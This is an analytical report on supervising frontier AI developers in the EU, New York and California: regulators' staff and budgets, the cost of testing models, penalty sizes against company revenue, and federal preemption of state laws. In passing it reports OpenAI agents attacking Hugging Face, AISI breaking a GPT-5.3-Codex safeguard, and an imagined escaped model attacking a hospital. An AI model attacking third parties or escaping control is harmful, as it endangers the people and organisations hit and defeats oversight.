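Twenty-two groups, including the National Whistleblower Center, wrote in support of the bill to the chairman of the Senate committee responsible for it, according to the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. As of June 2026, Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 1792*, listed no action on the bill after its referral to that committee on the day Grassley introduced it. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

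## Staff, budgets and technical expertise of the supervisors

Filings, audits and tips are useful only if the authorities have staff who can judge them. Most of the offices that check safety frameworks are new and small, and they compete with the companies they supervise for the same few specialists. The sums below are approved or announced amounts, not actual spending.

| Body | Money approved | Staff in post | Staff planned |
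|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office, all six units | €46.5 million (figure from about 2025) | About 145 (August 2026) | The posts in the next row |
| AI Office, the two enforcement units | No separate figure | 71 (end of July 2026), of whom roughly 36 to 40 work on model safety | About 40 more during 2027, if the budget allows |
| AI Office, outside evaluation contracts | €9.08 million in six lots | Contractors; no headcount announced | None announced |
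| EU scientific panel | No separate figure | 60 experts, as advisers (June 2026) | None announced |
| New York: DIGIT | $10.4 million, according to one news report | One full-time hire (September 2026), plus existing DFS staff | More hires; number not announced |
| New York: Attorney General's AI unit | No figure announced | A head (November 2026) | No number announced |
| New York: Binghamton center | $55 million from donors and the state university system | Two interim directors | About 80 researchers |
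| California: Cal OES, Department of Technology, Attorney General | None in SB 53; any money comes through the state budget | Not set in SB 53 | Not set in SB 53 |

### The AI Office

Only about half of the AI Office's staff work in the units that enforce the rules, so its total headcount overstates how many people check frameworks. The Office had about 145 staff in early August 2026, according to a Commission official cited in *EU blir världens AI-polis*, an article on the Swedish business site Dagens PS. Four of the six units that the European Commission lists for the Office deal with matters such as robotics, health and innovation policy. The other two, Regulation and Compliance and AI Safety, do the enforcement. They had 71 people between them when the Commission's powers began, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

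Published staff counts for the AI Safety unit, which supervises the most capable models, range from 36 to over 40. Before August, Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the unit had over 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, as Agence Europe reported. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 in late July. In late September the New York Times put the figure at about 40, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. If 5 to 15 providers have systemic-risk duties, as the Code's drafters expected, a staff of 36 would mean between two and seven people for each provider. The staff also develop test methods, answer the scientific panel and help to write guidance.

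Some reports make the unit sound larger than it is. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, wrote on 31 July that the EU was adding 38 people to the Office who would begin monitoring companies. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) describes about 40 contract posts in the two enforcement units during 2027, and applications closed on 8 September. The 38 are probably these planned posts, or possibly the existing team. Either way, adding them to the 71 would overstate the current staff by more than half. The planned posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget and its long-term budget for 2028 to 2034, and the Commission reserves the right to postpone or cancel the recruitment.

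The Commission wants to hire technology specialists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals. The specialists it wants include people who can test models for dangerous abilities, audit the security of model weights, assess biological or cyber risks, and understand the hardware on which companies train models. Contracts last one year at first and can run to six years in total, but a case that leads to a fine can take up to ten years. The specialist who first noticed a faulty test could be gone before the Commission has to defend its findings in court.

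Pay makes recruitment harder. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, an article from around September 2025, found recent job postings offering $55,000 to $120,000, with very little tax. Technical staff at the leading companies can easily earn seven figures. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, said these would be good salaries in almost any other sector, but "they don't compete" with what AI experts can get. Hiring takes months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. The office's staff must also be EU citizens, which excludes most of the British and American specialists who have tested frontier models.

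Hiring can be slow. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the post was still empty nine months later, and the safety unit also had no head. By August 2026 the Commission had named Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as adviser, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The Office has had some success in recruiting for the safety unit, whose early hires included Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and RAND, Simon Möller from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). But Transformer also found at least two people who had moved from the Office to AISI during 2025.

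### New York

DIGIT has one publicly announced full-time employee. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported on 21 September that Marc Gilman would be its deputy director and oversee the rollout of the RAISE Act. Gilman is a technology lawyer who teaches compliance at Fordham University's law school and was previously head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company. That background suits an office whose first job is to register companies and collect documents on time, but he would need other people to judge the quality of a test of a model's hacking ability.

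Some of those people may already work for the state. DFS staff with experience in cybersecurity and AI have been preparing for the act, along with the state's IT office and its homeland security division. WRFA reported in September that more full-time staff would join DIGIT "in the coming weeks and months". As of early December, the state appears not to have publicly announced who they are or how many staff the office will have.

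Finance.ua, a Ukrainian financial news site, reports that the state budget includes $10.4 million to implement the act, covering IT systems and the team that will monitor compliance. It does not name the budget document, so this figure is less certain than the others. If half of the money went to staff, at $200,000 a year per person including benefits and office space, it would pay for 26 people for a year. That would be a reasonable number for overseeing a few companies, though fewer than in the AI Office's safety unit. Most of the money should eventually come from the companies, since DFS will bill developers for the cost of administering the act.

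The Attorney General's new AI unit has a similar problem. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) identifies it as the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit (ASSET), headed by Cristy Phillips, formerly special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division. The unit will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act and of laws on chatbots and suicide, chatbot features for children, and intimate images. It must also draft policy proposals and give technical help to investigations elsewhere in the office. According to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026), it will work closely with the office's existing internet and technology bureau, which may provide much of its early expertise. A chatbot case with a grieving family will usually seem more urgent than a missed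 evaluation, so Phillips may have to reserve time for enforcing the framework rules.

The Binghamton center will have more scientists than DIGIT, but they do not work for the regulator. About 80 New York academics will contribute to the center, and most presumably have other research and teaching to do.

### California

SB 53 assigns work to Cal OES, the Department of Technology and the Attorney General but appropriates no money for it and, unlike New York's act, does not charge developers for their supervision. The funding has to come through the state's annual budget, either as new money or from what the three bodies already have, so they may have received new money even though the act provides none.

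Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI less than seven weeks after serving the September subpoena, which is some evidence that he has enough lawyers for at least one large AI case. The lawsuit is weaker evidence of technical skill, because it rests largely on an attack that had already happened and on OpenAI's own admissions. His staff did not have to determine from test records alone whether a model was dangerous.

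California's SB 53 provides for a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research, but that part of the act takes effect only if the legislature funds it. New York is further ahead, because the Binghamton center can already use Empire AI. Newsom has also looked to private auditors for expertise. In September he ordered officials to speed up California's new system for independent audits of AI models, StateScoop reports.

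A November survey by the National Association of Chief Information Officers suggests that the shortage is widespread. Of the officials who responded, 56% had no dedicated AI budget and 75% called insufficient staffing a major challenge. Most of them oversee their own government's use of AI rather than AI developers, but both jobs need people who understand the technology.

### What each task requires

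Reading a risk assessment requires someone who knows the subject well enough to notice what is missing, but no computing power or access to the model. Suppose the AI Office supervises ten providers with two models each, and receives two Model Reports or updates a year on every model. If one specialist in each of the Code's four specified risks spends a week on each document, that is 160 person-weeks a year, or less than the full-time work of four people. The Office can manage that now, provided it has a specialist in each of the four risks. DIGIT will have less to read, since the quarterly summaries may be short.

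Rerunning a dangerous-capability test is far more work. A team has to write tasks that the company has not seen, find the prompts and tools that bring out the model's full ability, run the test many times and check the results by hand. Suppose this takes five people six weeks for one risk on one model. Covering all four risks on the same 20 models would take 2,400 person-weeks, or about 55 people for a year, which is more than the whole safety unit. Even if the work took half as long, it would occupy about three-quarters of a 36-person unit. Ten testers could run about 14 such tests a year. The Office therefore has to choose which models to test, and a company with an unremarkable Model Report can expect nobody to repeat its tests.

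The computing cost of one test is a smaller obstacle. Suppose a model attempts each of 50 simulated networks ten times and uses 20 million tokens, the fragments of text that companies charge for, on each attempt. At $10 per million tokens, the 10 billion tokens used would cost $100,000. Much longer attempts could multiply this cost, but a well-funded regulator could still afford some of them.

Access to the right model is harder to arrange. Of the supervisors, only the European Commission can demand a version without safety filters, and the simplest way to test it is on the company's own servers. To run the model on its own machines, the Commission's AI Office would need enough hardware for a frontier model and security at least as strong as it expects of the company, because a copy of the weights in Brussels would be an obvious target for thieves.

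The Office seems to have the skills to check security claims, but not the access. Many people in the AI Safety unit come from cybersecurity, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, supports the Commission department that contains the AI Office. Suppose a company writes that only 40 employees can copy its model weights. To check this, an expert would have to look at the access logs and controls, and preferably try to get past the controls. Neither the Office nor DIGIT can enter a model developer's premises to do that under the EU's AI rules, and access to the model itself would hardly help, so both would depend on records that the company supplies.

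Litigation needs lawyers more than engineers, and all the authorities have access to experienced lawyers. The Commission has decades of practice in competition cases against large companies, and the two attorneys general routinely sue companies. They still need technical staff who can explain to a judge why five samples from the wrong version of a model matter, and who can withstand questions from the company's experts. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares the AI Office with the Commission team that enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. That team was larger and had direct experience of enforcing competition law. It opened its first formal case within months of its powers taking effect, but none of its early cases produced a fine in the first year.

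### Borrowed expertise

The AI Office has bought much of its testing capacity from contractors. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes a €9,080,000 tender for help assessing risks from general-purpose models. Four of the six lots match the Code's four specified risks, which include weapons and manipulation. A fifth covers "sociotechnical" risks, or harms that depend on how people and institutions use AI. According to a forum post, *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, the weapons lot is worth €1.8 million and the cyberattack lot €2 million.

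The nonprofit FAR.AI announced in February 2026 that it would lead the work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks for three years (*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*). Its partners are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which models AI risk. Three more organisations are subcontractors. The consortium will build risk scenarios and thresholds, develop evaluations, attack models to find weaknesses, and brief the Commission on new developments. The consultancy Technopolis Group won the sociotechnical lot, according to its *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office*.

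Contractors can employ specialists who are not EU citizens and pay more than the Commission's fixed scales allow, which solves two of the Office's recruitment problems. But the weapons lot comes to only €600,000 a year, which would pay for five full-time experts at €120,000 each and leave nothing for equipment or travel. The best-qualified firms may also have developers as clients, or hope to. When the contracts end, the Office may lose much of the knowledge of how to run the tests, unless its own staff have worked alongside the people who built them.

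The scientific panel adds 60 experts, many more than the safety unit has. They are most useful for questions that need rare knowledge and a few days of work, such as whether a company's threshold for biological risk is sensible. They cannot replace permanent staff, because they have other jobs and do not manage cases.

National AI security institutes have some of the deepest expertise. Transformer reported that the UK's AISI had about 250 employees in August 2025, around 90 of them technical, and had started with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million. It can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles and pay above normal civil-service rates. AISI does not supervise companies, which give it access voluntarily, but its findings can still help regulators. When AISI broke through a safeguard on GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI published the result in its system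 card, where any attorney general could read it. The EU, the UK, the United States, Japan and South Korea also belong to a network of institutes that is working on common test methods, which could spare each from developing its own.

American states could get similar help from the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million a year for the center, but StateScoop reports that the same draft would override state AI laws. If Congress passed it in that form, the states could consult the center but would have far fewer AI laws of their own to enforce.

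Fees like New York's are another way to pay for expertise. The EU already charges very large online platforms for their supervision under the Digital Services Act, but the AI Act does not appear to impose a similar fee on model providers, so the Office must compete with other EU programmes for funding. One risk of fees is that a regulator that depends on a few large companies for its income may hesitate to annoy them, although New York's developers cannot refuse to pay.

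### Whether it is enough

Few people outside the Commission think the AI Office has enough staff. The German MEP Axel Voss argued in December 2024 that the compliance and safety units alone should have at least 200. They had 71 in July 2026 and would reach about 111 if the Commission filled every post planned for 2027. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. AI Founders' Czech article *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) describes an open letter in which eight think tanks set the same target. Dagens PS reports that more than 150 will probably be needed to supervise the most powerful models. The two units also have other work, including the supervision of systems such as ChatGPT, which the Office now handles directly, so not all of the 111 would be checking safety frameworks.

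These targets are judgements, and none of the reports explains in detail the basis for its number. The arithmetic on testing suggests that they are about right if the Office is supposed to repeat companies' tests regularly. If it only reads documents, asks questions and tests a few models a year, 111 people could be enough. AI Founders concludes that, with the present staff, enforcement will mostly follow complaints. That fits the Office's first months, when its most detailed questions concerned incidents that were already public.

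Companies also have an interest in supervisors' technical expertise. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that frontier developers were interested in using the Code as a baseline worldwide, and he argued that experts would have to build it well for that to work. A developer that spends heavily on safety gains from a regulator that can tell its Model Report from a rival's weaker one.

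How the Office divides its staff may matter as much as how many people it has. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, warned the Commission in Dagens PS against putting all its enforcement resources into cybersecurity and loss of control because those risks make headlines. The warning seems fair for the safety unit, whose staff already lean towards cybersecurity. Manipulation is one of the Code's four specified risks, and a company could neglect it for a long time without causing a noticeable incident.

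Martino Lena doubts that more people would solve the problem, because extra experts would still "grade against standards set by providers". She is right that a larger staff cannot settle how much risk is acceptable, but a supervisor with its own testers does not have to take every standard from the companies. FAR.AI's contract includes producing thresholds for weapons risks. If those thresholds are good, the Office could use them to compare five companies' biological tests against a standard that none of the companies wrote. It would need enough specialists on its own staff to defend the thresholds when a company objected.

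## Penalties measured against company revenue

Even a supervisor with enough staff to catch breaches will have little influence over a company that gains more by breaking its framework than it could lose in penalties. The EU's maximum fine is a share of worldwide turnover, so it grows with the company. The state laws set fixed sums, which are tiny relative to the largest developers' revenue.

### The maximum penalties

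The table applies each maximum penalty to a company with $40 billion in yearly revenue. That is four times OpenAI's revenue for the third quarter of 2026, which Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) put at $10 billion, citing an unnamed source. The last row is the penalty California seeks from OpenAI, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

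| Law | Maximum penalty | For a company with $40 billion in revenue | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1.2 billion | 3% |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million | 0.0025% |
| New York and Illinois, first violation | $1 million | $1 million | 0.0025% |
| New York and Illinois, each later violation | $3 million | $3 million | 0.0075% |
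| New York and Illinois, missing disclosure statement | $1,000 a day | $365,000 for a full year | 0.0009% |
| California Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation per defendant | $2,500 | 0.000006% |

The EU caps fines at 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two limits are equal at €500 million of turnover. Below that, the €15 million limit applies, so a laboratory with €50 million in turnover could in theory be fined 30% of it. Article 101 requires fines to be proportionate, which makes such a fine unlikely.

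A $1 million penalty is about what OpenAI earned every 13 minutes in the third quarter. Earlier versions of New York's bill started at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Hochul reportedly wanted a flat $1 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Illinois adopted New York's final amounts (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Illinois penalties go into a fund linked to the state Attorney General's office, which may give the office a small extra reason to sue.

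Under the Unfair Competition Law, penalties against one defendant can reach $1 million only after 400 violations. California named two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, so 200 violations by each would be enough for a combined $1 million.

### Which revenue counts

EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) gives a higher figure than $40 billion, but that figure is a run rate, which projects recent sales over a full year. The EU's limit on fines depends on the company's actual turnover in the "preceding financial year". In EU competition law, similar wording refers to the year before the Commission's decision, and the AI Act probably means the same.

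The maximum fine for a company growing this fast depends heavily on the date of the decision. Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026), and Bloomberg reports about $17 billion for the third quarter. If the Commission fined Anthropic in December 2026, the fine could be at most about $138 million. In January 2027 the limit would rise to at least $1 billion, before counting fourth-quarter revenue. The Commission therefore has little reason to hurry a large fine.

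Bloomberg also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have historically calculated revenue differently. Suppose a company sells $10 billion of access to its models through a cloud provider, which keeps $2 billion. The company's turnover could be $10 billion or $8 billion, depending on the accounting, and the maximum fine would differ by $60 million.

The maximum fine could be much larger if a parent company's turnover counts. For a laboratory with $2 billion in turnover that belongs to a group with $300 billion, the maximum would be $60 million based on the laboratory's turnover and $9 billion based on the group's. In *Deutsche Wohnen*, the EU Court of Justice used the turnover of the whole economic unit for data-protection fines. Article 101 of the AI Act refers to the turnover of "providers", so a parent company could argue that the Act is narrower.

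Revenue is a rough guide to what a company can afford. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) cites a report that OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, so a $1.2 billion fine would add 11% to one quarter's loss. Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. Anthropic's 2025 accounts include a $1.5 billion settlement of the *Bartz* copyright lawsuit, about eleven times the maximum EU fine on that year's turnover.

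### When breaking a rule pays

The economist Gary Becker made a simple model of deterrence famous in 1968. Breaking a rule does not pay if

*p* × *F* > *G*

where *p* is the chance that an authority detects the breach and imposes a penalty, *F* is the penalty and *G* is what the company gains from the breach. Dividing the gain by the penalty gives the smallest chance that would deter a company that cared only about money.

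Suppose that in 2028 Company D, a developer with $40 billion in revenue, has promised to test each model for biological-weapons risks before release. The test would delay a new model by three weeks. The company expects the model to add $100 million a week in revenue, and to keep half of that after paying for computing. Skipping the test would earn it three more weeks of that profit, or $150 million.

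These figures are assumptions, but they are not excessive. OpenAI's quarterly revenue rose by about $3.3 billion between the second and third quarters, which is roughly $250 million more per week. Bloomberg attributes the company's renewed momentum partly to new models. Anthropic spent about 55% of its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026.

Company D also claims in its transparency report that it ran the test, and repeats the claim in a later public statement. The states could count the broken promise and the two false statements as three violations. On the reading that favours the states, the maximum penalty would be $3 million in California and $7 million each in New York and Illinois.

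| Penalty | Amount | Chance needed to deter Company D |
|---|---|---|
| EU maximum | $1.2 billion | 12.5% |
| One-tenth of the EU maximum | $120 million | 125% |
| Earlier New York bill, three violations | $70 million | 214% |
| All three states today, three violations in each | $17 million | 882% |
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 15,000% |

A figure above 100% means that the company would gain more than it paid even if it were certain to be penalized. The state penalties fall so far short of deterring violations that the exact assumptions hardly matter. Company D gains $50 million a week, so the three states' combined $17 million would deter it only if the test took less than about two and a half days. New York's earlier penalties would not have been enough by themselves either.

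State penalties come closer to deterring smaller companies. If the gain from skipping the test is proportional to revenue, a developer with revenue just above $500 million would gain about $1.9 million. Three violations in New York could cost it $7 million, so a 27% chance of paying would be enough to deter it. In the EU, the chance needed would stay at 12.5%, because both the fine and the gain grow with revenue.

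It is uncertain whether the AI Office could reach 12.5%. The earlier estimate was that ten testers could run 14 dangerous-capability tests a year, out of the 80 needed to cover 20 models and four risks, so they would have a 17.5% chance of repeating any particular test. That would be enough if repeating a test always exposed a company that had skipped it and led to the maximum fine. If this happened only half the time, the chance of a maximum fine would fall to about 9%, and Company D would do better to skip the test. Tips from employees would raise the chance, which is a good reason for the Office to invest in its whistleblower tool.

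### How courts might count violations

SB 53 sets a penalty "per violation" without defining a violation. If Company D sold the untested model for 100 days, the state might claim one violation or 100, for a maximum penalty of $1 million or $100 million. The company could argue that drafters who want a daily penalty say so expressly, as New York and Illinois did for missing disclosure statements. California's Attorney General could reply that other states' laws do not govern the meaning of SB 53, and that the act requires courts to interpret it liberally.

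The word "subsequent" in the New York and Illinois laws is also ambiguous. It could mean any violation after the first, or only one that follows a court's finding of an earlier violation. If the state proved five breaches in one lawsuit, the maximum would be $13 million on the first reading. On the second, the company could argue that the maximum is $5 million.

The Unfair Competition Law has a longer history in court, and judges have sometimes counted a great many violations. In a 1973 case under a related advertising law, the California Supreme Court counted one violation for each person a company had misled, rather than one for each false statement. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), an appeals court approved penalties of about $302 million over the marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had set the penalty at only $1,250 per violation but had found a very large number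 of misleading communications.

The maximum penalty in California's case against OpenAI therefore depends heavily on how a court counts violations. If it counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each named defendant, the maximum would be $400,000. If it instead counted a million Californian customers who had read misleading safety assurances, the maximum would be $5 billion, more than four times the EU's limit for a company with $40 billion in revenue. A $5 billion penalty is very unlikely, because the state would have to show that so many customers received the statements, and the constitution forbids grossly excessive fines. The judge must also consider a defendant's assets and net worth, so OpenAI's size would affect the penalty even though the law doesn't base penalties on revenue.

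The number of violations matters less under the AI Act because it caps fines at a percentage of revenue. Article 101 does not specify whether two separate infringements, such as an untested model and a false answer about it, could lead to two fines of up to 3% each. Its list of factors for setting penalties mentions a "periodic penalty payment", a charge that grows until the company complies, but it does not give the Commission the power to impose one.

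### What the formula leaves out

The largest omission on the company's side is that it could do something other than wait three weeks. Because the states let a developer weaken its own framework, Company D could openly drop the test and release the model on time. To deter the company from hiding the change, the $1 million penalty would then have to outweigh only the embarrassment of admitting it, which might cost far less than $150 million. State penalties could therefore encourage companies to disclose that they dropped a test, even though the penalties are too small to make them run it.

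Maximum fines are also rare. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million under the Digital Markets Act, which allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. The fine was less than 0.2% of Apple's revenue in its previous financial year, or under 2% of the maximum. If Company D were fined the same share of the AI Act's maximum, it would owe less than $24 million, and skipping the test would be very profitable. The state penalties depend on the severity of the violation, so an Attorney General may not get the full $1 million either.

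Court orders, by contrast, can strengthen deterrence. If a court made Company D surrender its $150 million gain, as California wants OpenAI to do with its profits, and pay the $17 million in state penalties, a 90% chance of being caught would deter it. The chance would still have to be that high because surrendering the gain only returns the company to its original position. An order to run every future test under a court's supervision would probably worry the company more.

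Removal from the market could cost a company more than a moderate fine. Suppose Europe accounts for a quarter of the profit from Company D's new model, or $12.5 million a week. If the Commission kept the model off the EU market for 12 weeks, the company would lose all of its $150 million gain. Each further month would cost it about $54 million, not counting customers who switched to a rival and stayed. If the danger is urgent, the Commission can remove a model before it has finished proving its case, whereas a fine might take years.

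Effects on investors are potentially the largest and the hardest to predict. Bloomberg reported in November that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and that Anthropic was aiming for $1.4 trillion in its share listing. A 1% fall in OpenAI's valuation would erase $12.5 billion, ten times the maximum EU fine in the table. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus warns investors of liabilities from autonomous AI that insurance may not cover. Once a company is listed, investors can also sue it for misleading them about safety, and their losses could far exceed any state penalty.

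But investors have not clearly punished unsafe conduct. OpenAI had completed an initial $11 billion of its new funding by November, four months after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Its annualized revenue stayed flat from the end of September to the end of November, but this may have been due to something other than the attack, such as price or competing models. A state penalty of $1 million would probably matter to investors only if they learned something new from the court's findings about how the company runs its tests.

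## Legal challenges to the supervisors' powers

Audits, filings and fines depend on the underlying laws staying in force. Opponents of the US state laws can ask Congress to override them, press legislators to weaken them, or argue in court that they violate the Constitution.

### The executive order against state AI laws

Valid federal law overrides state law, a rule called preemption. President Trump tried to use it without waiting for Congress. On 11 December 2025, he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

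The order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the task force has to persuade a court that the Constitution or a federal statute overrides the law. No federal statute yet requires safety frameworks, so SB 53 and the RAISE Act have little to conflict with. An argument that the state laws burden interstate commerce also looks weak, because California and New York treat local and out-of-state developers alike. In *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected that kind of challenge to a California rule on pork, even though the rule mostly affected farmers elsewhere.

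The Federal Trade Commission proposed another theory in July 2026, when it sought comment on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no federal lawsuit against SB 53 or the RAISE Act, and no public decision to withhold funds because of them. But pressure can weaken or stop state legislation without a court ruling. The Justice Department and xAI sued over Colorado's act, and the state replaced it with a weaker law in May before any court had decided the cases. In February the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that a frontier AI bill there was "unfixable". The bill, which would have required large developers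 to publish safety plans, had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

### The FRONTIER Act

Congress can preempt state AI laws, which the executive order cannot do. The leading bill comes from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. They began with a discussion draft in June, the Great American AI Act, which proposed preempting state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes the draft as covering laws "specifically regulating the development of" AI. A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the preemption.

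The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that followed in July, covers fewer laws but has no end date. Section 9 would forbid states to adopt or enforce any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party audits or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets.

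| State tool | Would it survive Section 9 as introduced? |
|---|---|
| Frameworks, transparency reports and summaries of internal-use risk | Probably not |
| Incident reports to Cal OES and DIGIT | Probably not |
| Illinois's yearly audit | Probably not |
| New York's registration and supervision fees | Unclear: ownership details are not risk information, but the bill also mentions registration requirements |
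| California's whistleblower protections | Probably, because they concern disclosures by employees, not developers |
| Consumer and nuisance law, which California is using against OpenAI | Yes, because the bill preserves generally applicable laws |

California could argue that SB 53's duties are not "new" because they have applied since January 2026. A developer would answer that Congress banned enforcing such laws as well as adopting them, and that the sponsors named SB 53 in a summary. The developer's reading seems more likely to win, though a court would give the text more weight than the summary.

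A more serious problem is that California might lose the power to enforce frameworks at least a year before the federal duty begins. Section 9 has no start date of its own, so it would presumably apply on enactment, but large developers would have at least a year to publish a federal framework. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the federal duty would begin on 1 March 2028 at the earliest, and a company that skipped a promised test in between might not have broken any framework law. Congress could fix this by delaying Section 9 until the federal duties begin.

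In return, the bill would create supervisory powers that no state has. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a federal official could require companies to have adequate frameworks as well as to follow them. Every large developer would need a yearly compliance audit. The very largest would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation to assess whether their safeguards keep risk acceptable. The bill defines risk as acceptable if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh it. This test is loose, because a company that expects its model to cure diseases could use it to justify a great deal of risk.

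The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A preliminary order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding.

The penalty for breaking the framework rules would be up to $1 million per day for each violation. Company D, the fictional developer that gained $150 million by skipping a test, could owe that much after 150 days if a court treated the missing test as a continuing violation. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and sue for these penalties. They could also seek court orders, which SB 53's penalty section does not provide for. But a state's case would have to wait if the US Attorney General sued over the same violations.

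Cal OES and DIGIT would have no comparable role. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group, objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

### Who supports the bill

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the bill with two more members from each party. Several of these sponsors praise a uniform standard in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), and Scott Peters, a California Democrat, contrasts it with a "fifty-state patchwork". By mid-November the bill had 11 co-sponsors, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). White House support is less certain. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported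 that the White House had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies.

The November elections, which gave Democrats control of both chambers from January, changed the bill's direction. On 19 November Trahan published a new outline with "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Obernolte has not accepted the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Her outline would also expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

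The bill may still not pass. The current version expires with this Congress in early January, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will have 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 usually needed to end debate, and the President could veto the bill.

Developers' positions are hard to determine. On 30 November, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called for federal legislation that would leave states "largely free to adopt stronger protections". Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI responded that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted was an October industry draft that would preempt certain state laws, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

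### One national rule or several

In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Obernolte and Trahan credit the states with "serious work" but argue that the risks don't stop at state lines. This is a good argument for a federal law, but it doesn't show that the law must replace state laws. An escaped model's attack on an Ohio hospital would be a national problem whether or not California had also required a report.

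The industry's case is mostly about cost. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), told a panel on 1 December that differing state rules burden small businesses most, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. One of his examples was conflicting laws on checking users' ages. The frontier laws are a poor example of this problem because they are nearly identical and require frameworks only from companies with revenue above $500 million.

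CCIA also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) attributes about $561 billion of this to extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, based on the association's own assumptions. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, so it is of almost no use for judging the cost of reporting an incident to DIGIT.

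Supporters of state action argue that Congress has left a gap. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's bill, told the same panel that states can test approaches for Congress to copy. He would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but warned that "Three years is a lifetime in AI". That objection applies even more to Section 9, which has no time limit. EPIC's Alan Butler argued that Congress should match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve direct conflicts.

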